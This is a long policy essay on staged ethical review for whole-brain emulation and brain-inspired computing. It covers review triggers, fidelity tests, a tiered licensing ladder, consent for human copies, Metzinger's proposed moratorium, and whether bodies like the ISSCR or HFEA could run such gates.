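The mixed design also has weaknesses. Teams may treat a project below the line as certified harmless, although nobody has examined it. Reviewers may approve everything, or they may fail to agree. The rule needs a default for disagreements, such as keeping provisional precautions in place until a fixed decision date. Birch insists that policymakers reach a decision rather than leave the matter open indefinitely.

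An inquiry is also less reassuring than a prohibition, because the public has to trust the people who conduct it. Regulators could publish the reasons for each inquiry's conclusion so that outsiders could check the judgment as well as the count. They could also keep an outright ban for work that nobody is yet prepared to defend, as the HFEA proposes for embryos past day 28.

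## Which milestones in an emulation project could trigger each gate?

Regulators can set a time limit for embryo research in days because every embryo starts at fertilisation and develops at about the same speed. An emulation has no such timetable. A copy of an adult mouse starts as an adult, so if it can feel, it can do so from the first second. The team can then pause, duplicate or reset the copy, or run it faster than real time. Gates for emulation would have to depend on other facts, ideally ones that a reviewer can check and a team cannot easily disguise.

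### Why a limit in days does not transfer

*Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) points out that with enough computing power, a team could run an emulation at almost any speed. Current models already vary widely in speed. A hobbyist's simulation of the complete male fly connectome, described in boat.horse's *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), runs 1.46 times faster than real time on a home graphics card. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) cites a supercomputer model of a human-scale cerebellum, with about 68 billion neurons, that ran 600 times slower than real time. In 14 days of machine time, the fly model would simulate about 20 days of activity and the cerebellum model about 34 minutes.

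Regulators could count the model's own simulated days instead, but a team could reset the model on day 13 and start again. No copy would reach day 14, though the program might run for years. The team could also run a thousand copies for a day each. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* describes quick, exact reproduction as one of the most basic features of software.

Age is also a poor guide to what an emulation can do. An embryo's nervous system develops with time, whereas an emulation may improve mainly because engineers keep adjusting it. Bradley and Saad illustrate this with a fictional company that builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. At first, Emma's settings are averages across many brains, and its processing is incoherent. Its thinking begins to resemble dreaming or psychosis only after the equivalent of several million years of biological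 processing, and it takes another million or so to become coherent.

The numbers are invented, but the order of events is plausible. Engineers have to run bad versions of an emulation to get a good one, so much of the total run time could come before anyone would call it faithful. A gate triggered only at completion would come too late to review any of those earlier runs.

### Counting simulated time

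The best substitute for a day limit is total simulated time across every copy and every reset. If a team runs 100 mouse copies for two simulated days each, it has used 200 mouse-days, whether the computers took an hour or a year. Simulators can log this easily because they advance in small steps of simulated time. The home fly model, for example, takes 200 steps to simulate 20 milliseconds.

A reviewer could check the log against the team's computing use. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified mouse brain would need about 0.1 petaflops, or 100 trillion calculations per second, to run in real time. A team that used 100 times as much computing power for a day could therefore have run about 100 mouse-days. The estimate is loose, because the computation per neuron in their figures varies more than tenfold, but a team that declared only five mouse-days would still need to explain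 the difference.

Capping computation would be simpler, but it would give teams a reason to update their models less often, since halving the interval between updates typically doubles the computation. Linssen and Koene warn that overly long intervals can make neurons fire in artificial synchrony. In an emulation that could feel, this might be something like a seizure.

Total simulated time doesn't distinguish 200 mouse-days in a maze from 200 in pain. A harmless fly model left running for a year would also accumulate far more simulated time than a mouse model in its first painful hour. Total simulated time therefore works better as a limit on approved projects than as the main test of which projects need approval.

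### What a team can declare before the first run

**Species.** A reviewer can usually tell the species from the source of the data, and a funder knows it before paying. Teams could make the species unclear by mixing sources, as Brunton's team did openly when it put a worm's connectome in a fly's body. They could also invent the wiring. In a post on aleph.se, Sandberg describes a simulation of 100 billion neurons that copied no animal, because the program generated random connections as needed. A reasonable rule would assign a mixed model to the most protected species that contributed wiring or recordings, and exclude purely random networks.

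**Share of the brain.** Zanichelli and colleagues grade models from a small circuit, through one or more brain areas, to roughly the whole brain and then the whole body. A list of regions is a better measure than a neuron count, because a team can lower the count by merging neurons. In the same post, Sandberg contrasts Spaun, a problem-solving model with 2.5 million neurons, with CyberChild, which had 21 neurons in each region but linked many regions. He worried about CyberChild, not Spaun, because he thought it was in a sense more meaningful as an organism. CyberChild was so small that it very probably felt nothing, but he was right to look at how the parts fitted together. A team might still split a brain across several machines or companies, so parts that exchange signals should count as one model.

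**Pain and reward circuits.** A good connectome labels cell types, so a reviewer could search the code for anything that stimulates neurons known to signal damage or punishment. Eon Systems, for instance, describes activating bitter-taste neurons, which flies find aversive. A team could disguise such a signal by calling it an "error term", but hiding which neurons receive it would be harder. If the team removes the circuits to avoid review, that is a good outcome, provided the experiment doesn't need them.

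A model without pain circuits could still be in distress. Linssen and Koene warn that cheap, low-fidelity human emulations might develop mental disorders that do not exist in nature. A lack of pain circuits should therefore lower the level of concern about a whole-brain model but not exempt it from review.

**Human origin.** Consent forms and tissue records show whether the data came from people. A team could try to avoid this trigger by averaging data from many volunteers, since the resulting emulation, like Emma, would correspond to none of them. The trigger should therefore be the use of any wiring data or recordings from human brains, whether from one donor or thousands. Size alone should not count as human origin, because a team can build a network with as many neurons as a human brain without copying anyone.

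### What shows only when the model runs

**Learning.** Zanichelli and colleagues grade learning by how long it lasts, from seconds to days to years. A reviewer could compare the model's connection strengths before and after a run, then check whether the run changed its later behavior. If a model can learn, a bad experience, such as a conditioned fear, can keep affecting it afterward. Mineault found that in some of the fly games, the copied brain was frozen and all the learning happened in an extra network attached to it. If a team does this, the emulation itself has not learned, and a reviewer could reasonably treat it as a fixed model.

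**Closed loop.** A model has a closed loop if cutting the return signal changes its inputs. The home fly model sees through a webcam, and its motor neurons drive a small walking machine whose motion sensors feed the fly's sense of balance. According to its maker, two other fly simulations, one of which plays Doom, lack this return path. But Doom's next frame depends on the player's last move, so the Doom fly also has a closed loop under a looser definition. A rule would have to specify whether game worlds count, and they should, because an emulated mouse could be frightened by a simulated cat. A closed loop can't be the only trigger, because a team could avoid it by replaying recorded sights and sounds.

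### Testing whether a copy is faithful

The remaining trigger, a match to the animal's behaviour, is the most informative and the hardest to measure. Researchers have proposed several kinds of test, and Zanichelli and colleagues recommend combining them because none is enough alone.

The ZAPBench benchmark tests how well models predict brain activity in larval zebrafish. A model receives 10 seconds of recorded activity and predicts the next 30, and its score is the average error across more than 70,000 neurons. The test is objective and easy to repeat. But a purely statistical program might predict well without copying the brain's wiring. The recordings also have only one frame per second, which is far too slow to show individual spikes.

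The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test", which assesses only a model's behaviour. A virtual animal passes if nobody can tell its behaviour from the living animal's in new surroundings, for example when a virtual beaver builds a dam. The test is still more of an idea than a procedure, and a trained controller might pass it without any copied brain, as the worm-driven fly suggests.

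Perturbation tests are better at distinguishing a copy from an imitation. Researchers switch off the same group of neurons in a living animal and in the model, then compare the effects. A model that only learned to imitate a fly's behaviour would not be expected to fail in the same way as a fly. A randomly wired network is a useful control, as the neuroscientist Benjamin Cowley suggested to The Transmitter. If it performs as well as the model with copied wiring, the copied wiring is not what produces the behaviour.

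Each of these tests needs a pass mark. Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2008 that a model's errors should be smaller than the animal's own variability. If a fly is shown the same moving stripe ten times and its turns typically differ by 12 degrees, a model that is off by 10 degrees would pass and one that is off by 30 would fail.

For human emulations, Linssen and Koene propose a battery that combines measures of network activity with standard psychological tests of memory, attention, language and planning, along with questions about personal memories. The emulation's results should match the original person's, so a dyslexic person's emulation should be dyslexic too. They acknowledge that there is no agreement on which tests to include or what score is good enough. In their view, a comprehensive battery would be necessary but not sufficient. Eon Systems said in March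 2026 that it was drafting its own framework for specifying fidelity.

One problem with using such tests as triggers is that it reverses the incentive. Scientists normally want their models to pass, but a team that wants to avoid review would want its model to fail, and could adjust it to do so. The simplest remedy is to rely on what teams claim. If a grant application, paper or advertisement says that a model behaves like the animal, reviewers should treat the model as having passed. Under that rule, Andregg's claim of 91 per cent "behavior accuracy" would have been a reason for review, and the prospect of review might have encouraged him to check the figure.

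Nobody can test a model without running it, so a gate before the first run has to depend on the design and on results from partial models or simpler animals. Later gates can use test results to determine what the team may do next.

### An illustrative ladder

The ladder below is an original illustration, not any organisation's proposal. A project goes to the highest step whose trigger it meets. The numbers are provisional, and a regulator would need to revise them as evidence came in.

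| Step | Trigger | Evidence required | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Registration | A runnable model of most of an animal's brain, or of several connected regions of a vertebrate brain | A one-page form giving species, regions, data sources, and whether the model learns or has a body | The team files the form, and files again if it changes the model substantially |
| 2. Notification | A whole-brain model that runs in a closed loop, keeps what it learns between runs, or receives pain or punishment signals | A comparison with a randomly rewired network, and a log of simulated time | The team may start at once, and the reviewer has 30 days to ask questions or move the project up |
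| 3. Committee review | A vertebrate model with a working midbrain or a substitute for one, or an insect copy that passes fidelity tests and exceeds 100,000 simulated animal-days | Test results, reasons for any pain, a budget of simulated time, and rules for stopping | Approval ends when the budget runs out, and the committee then renews, changes or refuses it |
| 4. National review | A whole mammal brain, or a model with human wiring that joins several brain regions | The committee's opinion, tests repeated by an outside team, and a plan for storing or deleting copies | Permission covers a stated number of runs, and later projects of the same kind may move down to step 3 |
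| 5. No permission without public decision | A model with human wiring that joins the cortex to a working midbrain or a substitute | A public inquiry, the donor's consent, and guarantees for the copy | The legislature votes to allow the work on stated terms, and until then nobody may run the model |

The midbrain appears in steps 3 and 5 because, according to some serious theories, it can support experience on its own, and because Birch's rule for organoids depends on the brainstem, which includes the midbrain. A substitute is any added code that does the same job, such as switching the model between sleep and waking.

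Insect emulations stay at step 2 unless the project exceeds 100,000 fly-days. Experiments on living flies need no review, but software can reach a scale that no fly laboratory could. One graphics card running at 1.46 times real time would take almost 190 years to simulate that many fly-days, so the limit would not affect hobbyists. A company with a few hundred cards could pass it within a year.

Sandberg's post gives a reason to register even models that feel nothing. He observes that "it is just a simulation" is a comfortable default for institutions because it avoids extra work and conflict, and that once people have decided something does not matter morally, many will be motivated to keep it that way. Someone who has already registered a fly model will find it less strange to be asked to register a mouse model. Supporters of emulation have also called for early preparation. The *Ethics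 Framework* of the Carboncopies Foundation, where Linssen and Koene work, says that developers should establish oversight before they need it, although its summary names no triggers.

The boundary between steps 2 and 3 is the weakest part of the ladder because experts must judge whether an insect copy has passed its fidelity tests, or whether a piece of code performs the functions of a midbrain, and they will sometimes disagree.

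### Four animal projects on the ladder

When a game uses a fly connectome model, the model's publisher registers it once, and people who download it file nothing unless they change it substantially. If the game forms a closed loop with the model, the publisher of the game code also sends a notification that includes the rewired-network comparison. The dopamine stimulation in one Doom project might count as a punishment signal, but that would also require only notification. Most of the 2026 demonstrations would need nothing beyond notification, since Mineault found that the fly's wiring contributed little to them.

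Eon's fly had a body but largely lacked learning. Suppose a team adds learning, then trains 1,000 copies to avoid a smell by pairing it with a bitter taste for two simulated hours. This project would meet all three triggers for notification. If a randomly rewired fly learns just as well, the learning comes from the added code and there is little to worry about. If only flies with the copied wiring learn, and switching off particular neurons impairs learning as it would in a living fly, the team has something much closer to an emulation.

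The experiment would use about 83 fly-days, so it would still not go to a committee. The reviewer might suggest using fewer copies, or rewarding right choices with sugar instead of punishing wrong ones with a bitter taste. Reviewers would also learn from the results how well the fidelity tests work before anyone relies on them for a mouse.

A model of the whole mouse cortex, with its connected visual, motor and other areas, would go to step 1. A patch of cortex would not need to be registered, however many neurons it had. For example, the 2009 simulation mentioned in Sandberg's post had 22 million neurons but amounted to a generic piece of cortex with some realistic rhythms.

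This placement is the most debatable. Birch's brainstem rule would exempt isolated cortical tissue, but modellers often feed a simulated cortex artificial background input to keep its neurons firing. Steady noise is not much like a brainstem, but input that put the cortex into a realistic waking state might be, which would move the model up to step 3. Someone who thinks looping signals within the cortex are enough for experience would want a committee involved earlier.

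An emulation of a whole mouse brain goes to national review before its first run. The team could not prove beforehand that the copy was faithful and would struggle to prove it afterwards. Researchers can record about a million neurons at once in a living mouse, roughly 1 per cent of its brain, so they could check most of the model only against the animal's behaviour and responses to perturbation.

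Reviewers could therefore start by allowing only a few simulated minutes with the pain circuits switched off, and the team would stop if it saw seizure-like activity. If the results looked sound, the reviewers could allow a day, and then the longer runs that an experiment needs. This would add months to the project, but *State of Brain Emulation 2025* lists a mouse emulation among projects that would cost about a billion dollars or more, so the review would be a small part of the total cost.

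### Copying a person

A human emulation would go to step 5, and nobody could run it without a public decision. This is milder than the moratorium Metzinger wants, because a legislature could approve the emulation. The legislature would have to consider what the donor agreed to and what the copy may refuse.

Mapping requires a dead brain, so donors would have to consent while alive and could not withdraw consent after seeing the result. Donors should decide how many copies may run, for what purposes, who may read the memories, and what happens to the copies if the company fails. If a team wants to combine many brains, as in the Emma scenario, each volunteer should know that the result may be a new mind that isn't a copy of any of them.

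The donor's consent is necessary but may not be sufficient. If the copy remembers signing the form and still agrees with it, the consent could seem to be its own. But the donor might have agreed to painful experiments that only the copy would go through. Linssen and Koene expect that a person's needs, desires and goals could change after uploading, so they suggest testing an emulation immediately after it starts. For the same reason, a team should ask the copy for its own consent as soon as the copy can understand the question, and again from time to time. Early, faulty copies might not be able to answer. Ordinary research ethics gives more protection to people who cannot consent, and there is no good reason to give such copies less.

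A copy might also ask to be stopped. Linssen and Koene describe a suffering emulation that asks its operator to end the simulation and destroy the backups, and they compare this with euthanasia. Operators might disagree about whether to comply, and laws might restrict them. As a gentler first step, an operator can pause an emulation without destroying it, and should do so as soon as the emulation asks. Deletion is permanent, so it should require a repeated request and an independent assessor.

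Backups complicate an emulation's request to be deleted. Sandberg told Live Science that an emulation could suffer a "partial death", in which someone destroys it and restores it from a backup without its latest memories. Suppose a copy asks to be deleted on Friday and the operator restarts Monday's backup, which never made that request. If the copy found its existence unbearable, the restart puts it through the same week again. A request to stop should therefore bar the operator from restarting earlier versions unless the conditions that led to the request have changed. It should not affect copies that have been living separate lives and want to go on. *Can software suffer?* lists ending one version while others keep running as an open question.

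The opposite right, to be kept running, could be more expensive. Sandberg argues that if it would be wrong to end the life of a human patient, it would be wrong to switch off an emulation in the same condition. MercatorNet quotes his worry that this could leave society with a large number of emulation "patients". For example, a copy with a simulated mental illness might need computers and care indefinitely after the experiment that created it ended.

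Linssen and Koene suggest that regulations could give emulated people ownership of the hardware they run on, much as people own their bodies, and set a minimum fidelity below which no operator may run them. Ownership would protect a copy from a landlord, but someone would still have to pay for its electricity. A legislature could require the team to set aside enough money before the first run to keep every copy running for a stated period, as some countries require mining companies to fund land restoration before they dig. If the team could not afford that for 100 copies, it would have to make fewer.

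## Should the gates also cover neuromorphic and brain-inspired AI?

Review triggers such as species, brain regions and wiring data apply only to models copied from an animal. Engineers also build systems that borrow ideas from brains without copying one, and some are thousands of times larger than any fly model. If such a system could suffer, it would deserve review as much as a model of a mouse brain. But nearly all of these systems do routine jobs, and a gate that covered every one would leave reviewers little time for the few that might be able to suffer.

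### From chatbots to copied brains

Ordinary neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots, resemble brains least. Their units pass numbers forward through layers, and training sets the strength of each link. Engineers measure a network's size by counting these strengths, called parameters, and the largest openly published language models have a trillion or more. A parameter is closer to a synapse than to a neuron, so the count is a poor guide to how such a model compares with an animal.

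A connectome-constrained network starts from an animal's wiring map, and training fills in what the map leaves out, such as the strength of each connection. The largest complete maps come from flies, so these networks are currently limited to about 166,000 neurons.

Neuromorphic machines are much bigger. Intel's Hala Point, built from 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, supports up to 1.15 billion neurons. Intel compares its neuron capacity to that of an owl's brain or a capuchin monkey's cortex, according to Data Center Dynamics. In August 2025 Zhejiang University unveiled Darwin Monkey, which has 960 chips, over 2 billion neurons and more than 100 billion synapses. Its engineers say it can mimic the workings of a monkey's brain, according to insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025). They hope neuroscientists will use it for simulations and that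 it will be a step towards human-level AI, according to Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer*.

The animal comparisons are based on neuron counts, which make the machines look more like brains than they are. Darwin Monkey has about 50 synapses per neuron and Hala Point about 110, while the male fly map has about 750 connections per neuron. Nobody has mapped a monkey's brain, so Darwin Monkey can't contain a copy of one. The machines' figures also describe the largest network each could run, which may be larger than the one it is running today.

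Copies of particular brains are the smallest group, and no attempt so far has gone beyond the size of a fly's brain. A mouse emulation would need about 70 million neurons, or 6 per cent of Hala Point's neuron capacity.

### Three ways to set the scope

A regulator could define the gates' scope by origin, structure, or function. An origin test would cover systems whose builders copied an animal's nervous system. A structure test would cover anything built like a brain, for example from spiking neurons. A function test would cover any system that shows indicators of consciousness, whatever its source or design.

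| System | Origin | Structure | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model behind a chatbot | Out | Out | Disputed |
| Fly wiring retrained to play a game | In | In | Disputed, because the copied wiring may do little of the work |
| Phone-network software on a neuromorphic chip | Out | In | Out |
| Monkey-sized spiking network with invented wiring | Out | In | Depends on how the network is organised |
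| Faithful mouse emulation | In | In | In, on most functionalist theories |

Origin is the easiest criterion to check, because a team has to get its wiring data from somewhere. It also fits specialist opinion fairly well. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 specialists for *Futures with Digital Minds*. The specialists thought brain simulations were the kind of computer system most likely to support experience in principle, although they expected machine-learning systems to do so first. A scope based on origin would therefore cover the strongest candidates but might miss the earliest.

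Structure is the worst of the three criteria. Ericsson's research arm uses neuromorphic Loihi 2 chips to make telecoms equipment more efficient, and that work doesn't need ethics review. A loose definition of brain-like structure would cover much of the software industry, because even the networks that sort photographs on a phone borrow from studies of the cat's visual cortex. A strict definition based only on the chip would miss a mouse emulation running in an ordinary data centre.

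A criterion based on function would target what matters, but a regulator could not apply it without answering a question that consciousness scientists have not settled.

### Why the theories disagree about hardware

In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) trace much of the disagreement about consciousness to the level at which theories describe a system. A description can cover only the system's behaviour, or it can also cover the computations behind that behaviour, the physical causes and effects inside the machine, the way a living body maintains itself, or the body's interactions with its environment. Each major theory holds that consciousness depends on a particular one of these levels, so two scientists can agree on every fact about a chip and still disagree about whether it is conscious.

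Most functionalists choose the computational level, so on their view the same mouse model would have the same experiences, if any, on Hala Point, on graphics processors or on a roomful of laptops. But some computations, such as analogue ones, are impossible on the conventional hardware that AI now uses, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI*. If consciousness required such a computation, the choice of chip would matter even to a functionalist.

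Under integrated information theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, consciousness depends on a system's physical structure. The theory gives each system a score, called phi, for how much the whole does beyond what its parts would do separately. Roughly, a theorist considers every way of cutting the system in two and uses the cut that destroys least. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, write that networks in which signals only run forward are not conscious, though even some very simple systems may have a little experience. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) points out that an ordinary computer does not qualify as conscious under the theory even when it runs a flawless simulation of a human brain, because its circuits stay the same whatever the program. By contrast, *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) states that a silicon brain would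 be conscious as people are if its physical circuits had a similar causal structure.

A neuromorphic chip might therefore qualify where the same model on an ordinary computer would not. Today's chips may not qualify, however. Hala Point has about 140,000 processing cores, each of which updates roughly 8,000 neurons in turn. Physically, each neuron is a set of stored numbers, much as it is in a laptop. A chip with a separate circuit for every neuron would be a better candidate.

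No regulator could use phi as a trigger. Calculating it exactly requires comparing the ways to cut a system in two, and a system of only 300 parts, about the number of neurons in a worm, has about 10<sup>90</sup> of them. Even an exact score could not be checked, because, as *Neuromorphic Correlates of Artificial Consciousness* (2024) notes, there is no "consciousness meter". A rule that followed the theory would also be easy to evade, because a team could move its mouse emulation from a neuromorphic chip to a rented server and leave the gate's scope without changing the model.

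A suitable chip would give reviewers a further reason for concern, since two families of theory would then support that concern. Ordinary hardware would remove the concern only for someone nearly certain that functionalism is false. Teams should declare their hardware, but whether the gates apply should not depend on it.

### Indicators as a screen

The best-developed method for judging function comes from Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, who published it in 2023 and updated it in 2025. They look at a system's internal workings instead of its behaviour, to avoid the gaming problem that Birch describes. The 2023 version has fourteen indicators, according to *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026). They come from global workspace, recurrent processing and higher-order theories, as well as predictive processing, which describes the brain as constantly predicting its inputs and correcting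 its errors, and attention schema theory, which ties consciousness to the brain's model of its own attention.

An assessor might ask whether information becomes available to memory, planning and control at once, whether signals loop back, and whether the system represents its own internal states. Each answer raises or lowers the probability that the system is conscious. *Sentient AI in robots and agents* recommends judging all the indicators together, because none is sufficient alone and the absence of a single disputed one proves little.

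The original method produces only probabilities and does not specify what duties people have toward a system that scores highly. *When Should We Protect AI?* tries to address this by sorting the indicators into five dimensions relevant to welfare and setting thresholds at which protective duties begin. A regulator could adapt the idea by ending the inquiry when the score is low and moving to a full review when it is higher.

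Indicator scores are much less reliable than they look. Florentin Koch (2026), in *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, identifies two problems. The first is that we can't check the scores against known cases, because there is no set of machines whose consciousness is already known. We can check a weather forecaster, for example, by counting how often it rains on days with a 70 per cent forecast. The second is that scientists test their theories mainly on people and animals, and assume that an indicator means the same thing in a machine. *Can we assess consciousness in AI?* makes a related point from a biological perspective, and questions whether we are in a position to judge any particular AI conscious.

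Chandaria and colleagues' model combines indicator evidence with an assessor's confidence in each level of description. For current language models, the result ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the assumptions used, and they warn against reading this as an established range. Because assessors using such a screen could disagree about whether to flag the same system, it can't by itself determine which projects the law covers.

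A scope based on indicators would also widen as AI improved. The same report finds that the indicators overlap closely with the features that general intelligence seems to require, so better AI would tend to score higher whether or not it felt anything. Within a few years, the scope might cover most advanced commercial AI.

The method adds less for emulations, but its use there is better justified. A mouse's brain has many feedback loops, so a faithful copy will have them too, and a reviewer has little need of a checklist to find them. Koch's second problem is smaller, at least for functionalists, because the copy keeps much of the organisation in which scientists studied the indicator.

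### Metzinger's moratorium

In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) proposes a ban until 2050 on all research that "directly aims at or indirectly and knowingly risks" creating artificial consciousness. This would avoid the problem of sorting cases because all such research would stop. He argues that nobody should risk a large and irreversible increase in suffering without very good reasons. Since there is no accepted theory of consciousness or suffering, nobody can calculate the risk that conscious machines would multiply and suffer, and he thinks it wrong to run incalculable risks of this size. Better evidence could end the ban early or extend it, and he argues that there is also a duty to fund the research that would supply that evidence.

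Metzinger also describes four conditions for suffering. A system must be conscious, have a model of itself, have states with negative value, and be unable to recognise those states as representations, so that it experiences the pain as real and its own. If engineers block any one of these, the system can't suffer. *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering* (2020) explores such designs, and he takes from it the idea that a system might keep its self-model and its aversions while recognising both as representations.

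Emulation researchers mostly lack this option. An engineer designing an AI can leave out a condition, but a faithful copy is meant to keep whatever the animal had. Metzinger's phrase "knowingly risks" would cover a whole-mouse emulation on almost any reading, since its builders would be copying an animal they already believe can suffer.

His commercial argument deserves more attention than it gets. If suffering made machines learn faster, companies could have a financial reason to create it. Anyone training an emulated animal with punishment signals would face that temptation directly.

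### Replies to the moratorium

Krzanowski (2024), in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, calls Metzinger's argument a category error. He says Metzinger assigns a property of living creatures to imaginary machines, then demands action in the real world. Krzanowski is right that there is no direct evidence of machine suffering. But he also says Metzinger claims that every conscious system suffers, which the four conditions contradict. Precaution requires only a realistic possibility of suffering, not proof that machines and animals are equivalent. His objection is weakest for emulations, because their builders would copy the relevant circuits from an animal that does suffer.

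*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) makes a stronger case against stopping research on AI consciousness. The research could produce tests that prevent suffering, and stopping it would not guarantee that nobody creates a conscious system. The principles therefore prioritize work on assessing consciousness and preventing mistreatment. Metzinger himself had warned that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering might be the first to produce it.

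Specialists are fairly sympathetic to a pause. Caviola and Saad asked them about pausing the creation of digital minds until 2040, and the 65 who answered rated the idea 5.1 on average, on a scale from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good). Only eight thought it a bad idea. However, respondents had to ignore whether anyone could enforce the pause, and the survey probably over-represents people who take digital minds seriously.

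Some respondents worried that computing power would build up during a pause and that digital minds would then arrive suddenly and in large numbers. The same could happen with emulation, because laboratories could keep recording and mapping brains while a ban stopped them from running the copies. When the ban ended, they could run all the copies at once, without the experience of small, supervised runs that staged review would have given them.

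Others did not know what a moratorium would forbid. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) also treats deciding which research to include as the main difficulty. It recommends halting or slowing work that directly aims at conscious AI, and considers a selective ban more feasible than a ban on all AI research. But a ban based on researchers' aims covers only those who admit them, and a company trying to make a mouse emulation more lifelike could say it was studying drugs.

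### Narrow, but hard to relabel

A scope based on origin is the most workable of the three, provided that a team can't escape it by renaming its project. A useful test is whether any part of the model stands for a particular part of an animal's brain. In a fly model, for example, a given unit stands for a specific neuron, while in a coarse mouse model, a block of units might stand for a patch of cortex. Calling either model a "brain-inspired controller" would not remove that correspondence from the code or data files.

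The same question excludes most routine engineering from the gates. Nothing in Ericsson's software represents part of an animal. The BrainLM network is a closer case because it learned to predict human brain scans, but its internal units were never meant to match anyone's neurons.

Teams might still try to avoid the rule by generating a mouse's wiring from published averages instead of a map, but the gates would apply because the units would still represent mouse cell types. They might also train an ordinary network to reproduce an emulation's outputs and then delete the emulation. The new network is less concerning, since it may have learned the behaviour without the mechanisms behind it. Registering it and recording which emulation it learned from would probably be enough.

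Brain-like systems that copy no actual brain would remain outside the gates. The most worrying of them could be covered with little extra work by requiring a team to notify the reviewer if it set out to create experience or claimed that its system worked like an animal's brain. Darwin Monkey's publicity would meet the second condition, and a reviewer could probably close the file within an hour after learning that the machine did not copy a monkey's wiring. Indicators could help with the harder cases, as one piece of evidence among several.

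Language models need separate rules. Their reports of feelings are poor evidence because of the gaming problem, and the specialists who can judge a mouse emulation have no special skill at judging a chatbot. Metzinger (2025), in *Applied ethics*, now considers the most immediate danger to be "social hallucinations", in which many people wrongly come to believe that machines are conscious. Sending every chatbot through a gate designed for copied animals could encourage that belief. But if some functionalists are right that language models could be conscious, limiting the gates by a system's origin would leave out the systems that already run in the largest numbers.

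## Who could credibly run the gates, scientific societies or a licensing authority?

If the gates covered only models copied from animals, a small body could manage them. Neighbouring fields offer two precedents. A scientific society can write guidelines and rely on funders, journals and universities to enforce them, as the ISSCR does for stem cell research. Alternatively, a government can set up a licensing authority with inspectors and the backing of criminal law, like Britain's HFEA. The ISSCR can revise part of its guidelines in about a year but can't enforce them itself, whereas the HFEA can enforce its rules but needs Parliament to change the most important ones.

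### Seven tests of credibility

Seven questions help to show whether a body could run the gates credibly:

- **Expertise.** Could it tell whether a virtual fly walks because of its copied wiring or because of a trained controller?
- **Independence.** Could its members refuse a project without risking their own jobs, grants or friendships?
- **Power to refuse.** What happens to a team that goes ahead anyway?
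- **Speed.** Can it decide a case in weeks and change a rule in months?
- **Reach.** Does it cover a company that spends its own money?
- **Legitimacy.** Would people outside the field accept its decisions, including the ones they disliked?
- **Money.** Could it still pay its staff after public interest had moved on?

Brain emulation is a small field, so few experts will be independent. Consulting the public makes a decision more legitimate but also slower. Because these qualities are hard to combine, several bodies together may do better than any single one.

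### How a society's guidelines bind

Leonard Zon started the ISSCR early this century, when several countries were debating how to regulate embryonic stem cell lines and scientists had no international forum on the subject. According to *100 plus years of stem cell research*, the society's annual meetings have grown from about 500 people to between 3,000 and 4,000, with attendees from more than 60 countries.

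The ISSCR leaves project review to institutions, regions or countries, which may use an existing committee if it has the right expertise. Reviewers should include scientists and ethicists who are not involved in the project, people who know the local law, and community members who do not work for the institution.

The guidelines depend on other organisations for enforcement. According to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, university committees use them to review projects, grant-makers require or encourage compliance, and journals check that papers follow them. The 2025 update also recommends that proposals and papers on embryo models state which review category the work falls into. This takes almost no effort and lets other scientists challenge a team's classification of its own work.

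The society has influence over people who want a grant, a publication or a university job, but a company with private investors may need none of these. It cannot enter a laboratory, demand its records or fine it. This gap in the society's reach would be wider in emulation than in stem cell science. Eon Systems announced its virtual fly in its own posts, and the hobbyists who followed had no employer or journal to satisfy.

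How quickly the society responds depends on whether it chooses to act. It seldom revises its guidelines, but its 2025 update on embryo models followed a year of deliberation, according to BioNews' *ISSCR requires expanded oversight of embryo models, bans ectogenesis*. The society has no obligation to give organoids the same attention.

Even the updated rules can miss a project that is split across several protocols. Lewis and Holm (2026), in *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines*, point out that committees usually review one protocol at a time. A laboratory could develop placental tissue, a model of the womb lining and other parts under separate protocols, none of which needs specialised review, and go to a committee only when it combines them. They propose a "consultation trigger", a short notification when a team plans to combine such parts into something more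 like an embryo.

Emulation projects already combine parts that were developed separately. Eon built its emulated fly from other laboratories' parts, none of which would have worried a reviewer on its own. If a team notified reviewers when it planned to connect such parts, the notice would come early enough to be useful, and the laboratories that made the parts would not have to file one.

### How the British authority works

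The HFEA's *Embryo research in the UK* (2011) describes two legal tests for research on human embryos. The research must serve a purpose listed in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, such as learning about serious disease, and the use of embryos must be necessary for that purpose. Research licences last up to three years, according to the government's guide *Human fertilisation and embryology licence*.

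The HFEA's *Standard Licence Conditions* (2022) tie each licence to named premises and a "person responsible", who must supervise the work. Inspectors may enter at any reasonable time, examine equipment and records, and observe the work. If the authority asks for information in writing, the team has 28 days to supply it. The authority can revoke a licence, and growing an embryo past the legal limit is a crime.

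Some of these terms would need changing for software. Tying a licence to named premises would be of little use when a model can run in any data centre, and a team could lose or alter a log in 28 days. An emulation licence could instead cover a particular model wherever it runs, and require the team to send its logs automatically. Having a person responsible would be as useful as in embryo research, because an inspector would know whom to ask.

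The authority almost never refuses a research project. From 2004 to 2014 it granted 158 research licences and refused four, three of them in 2004, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. According to a later answer on the same site, from about mid-2023, the authority's Licence Committee had rejected no research applications since March 2011.

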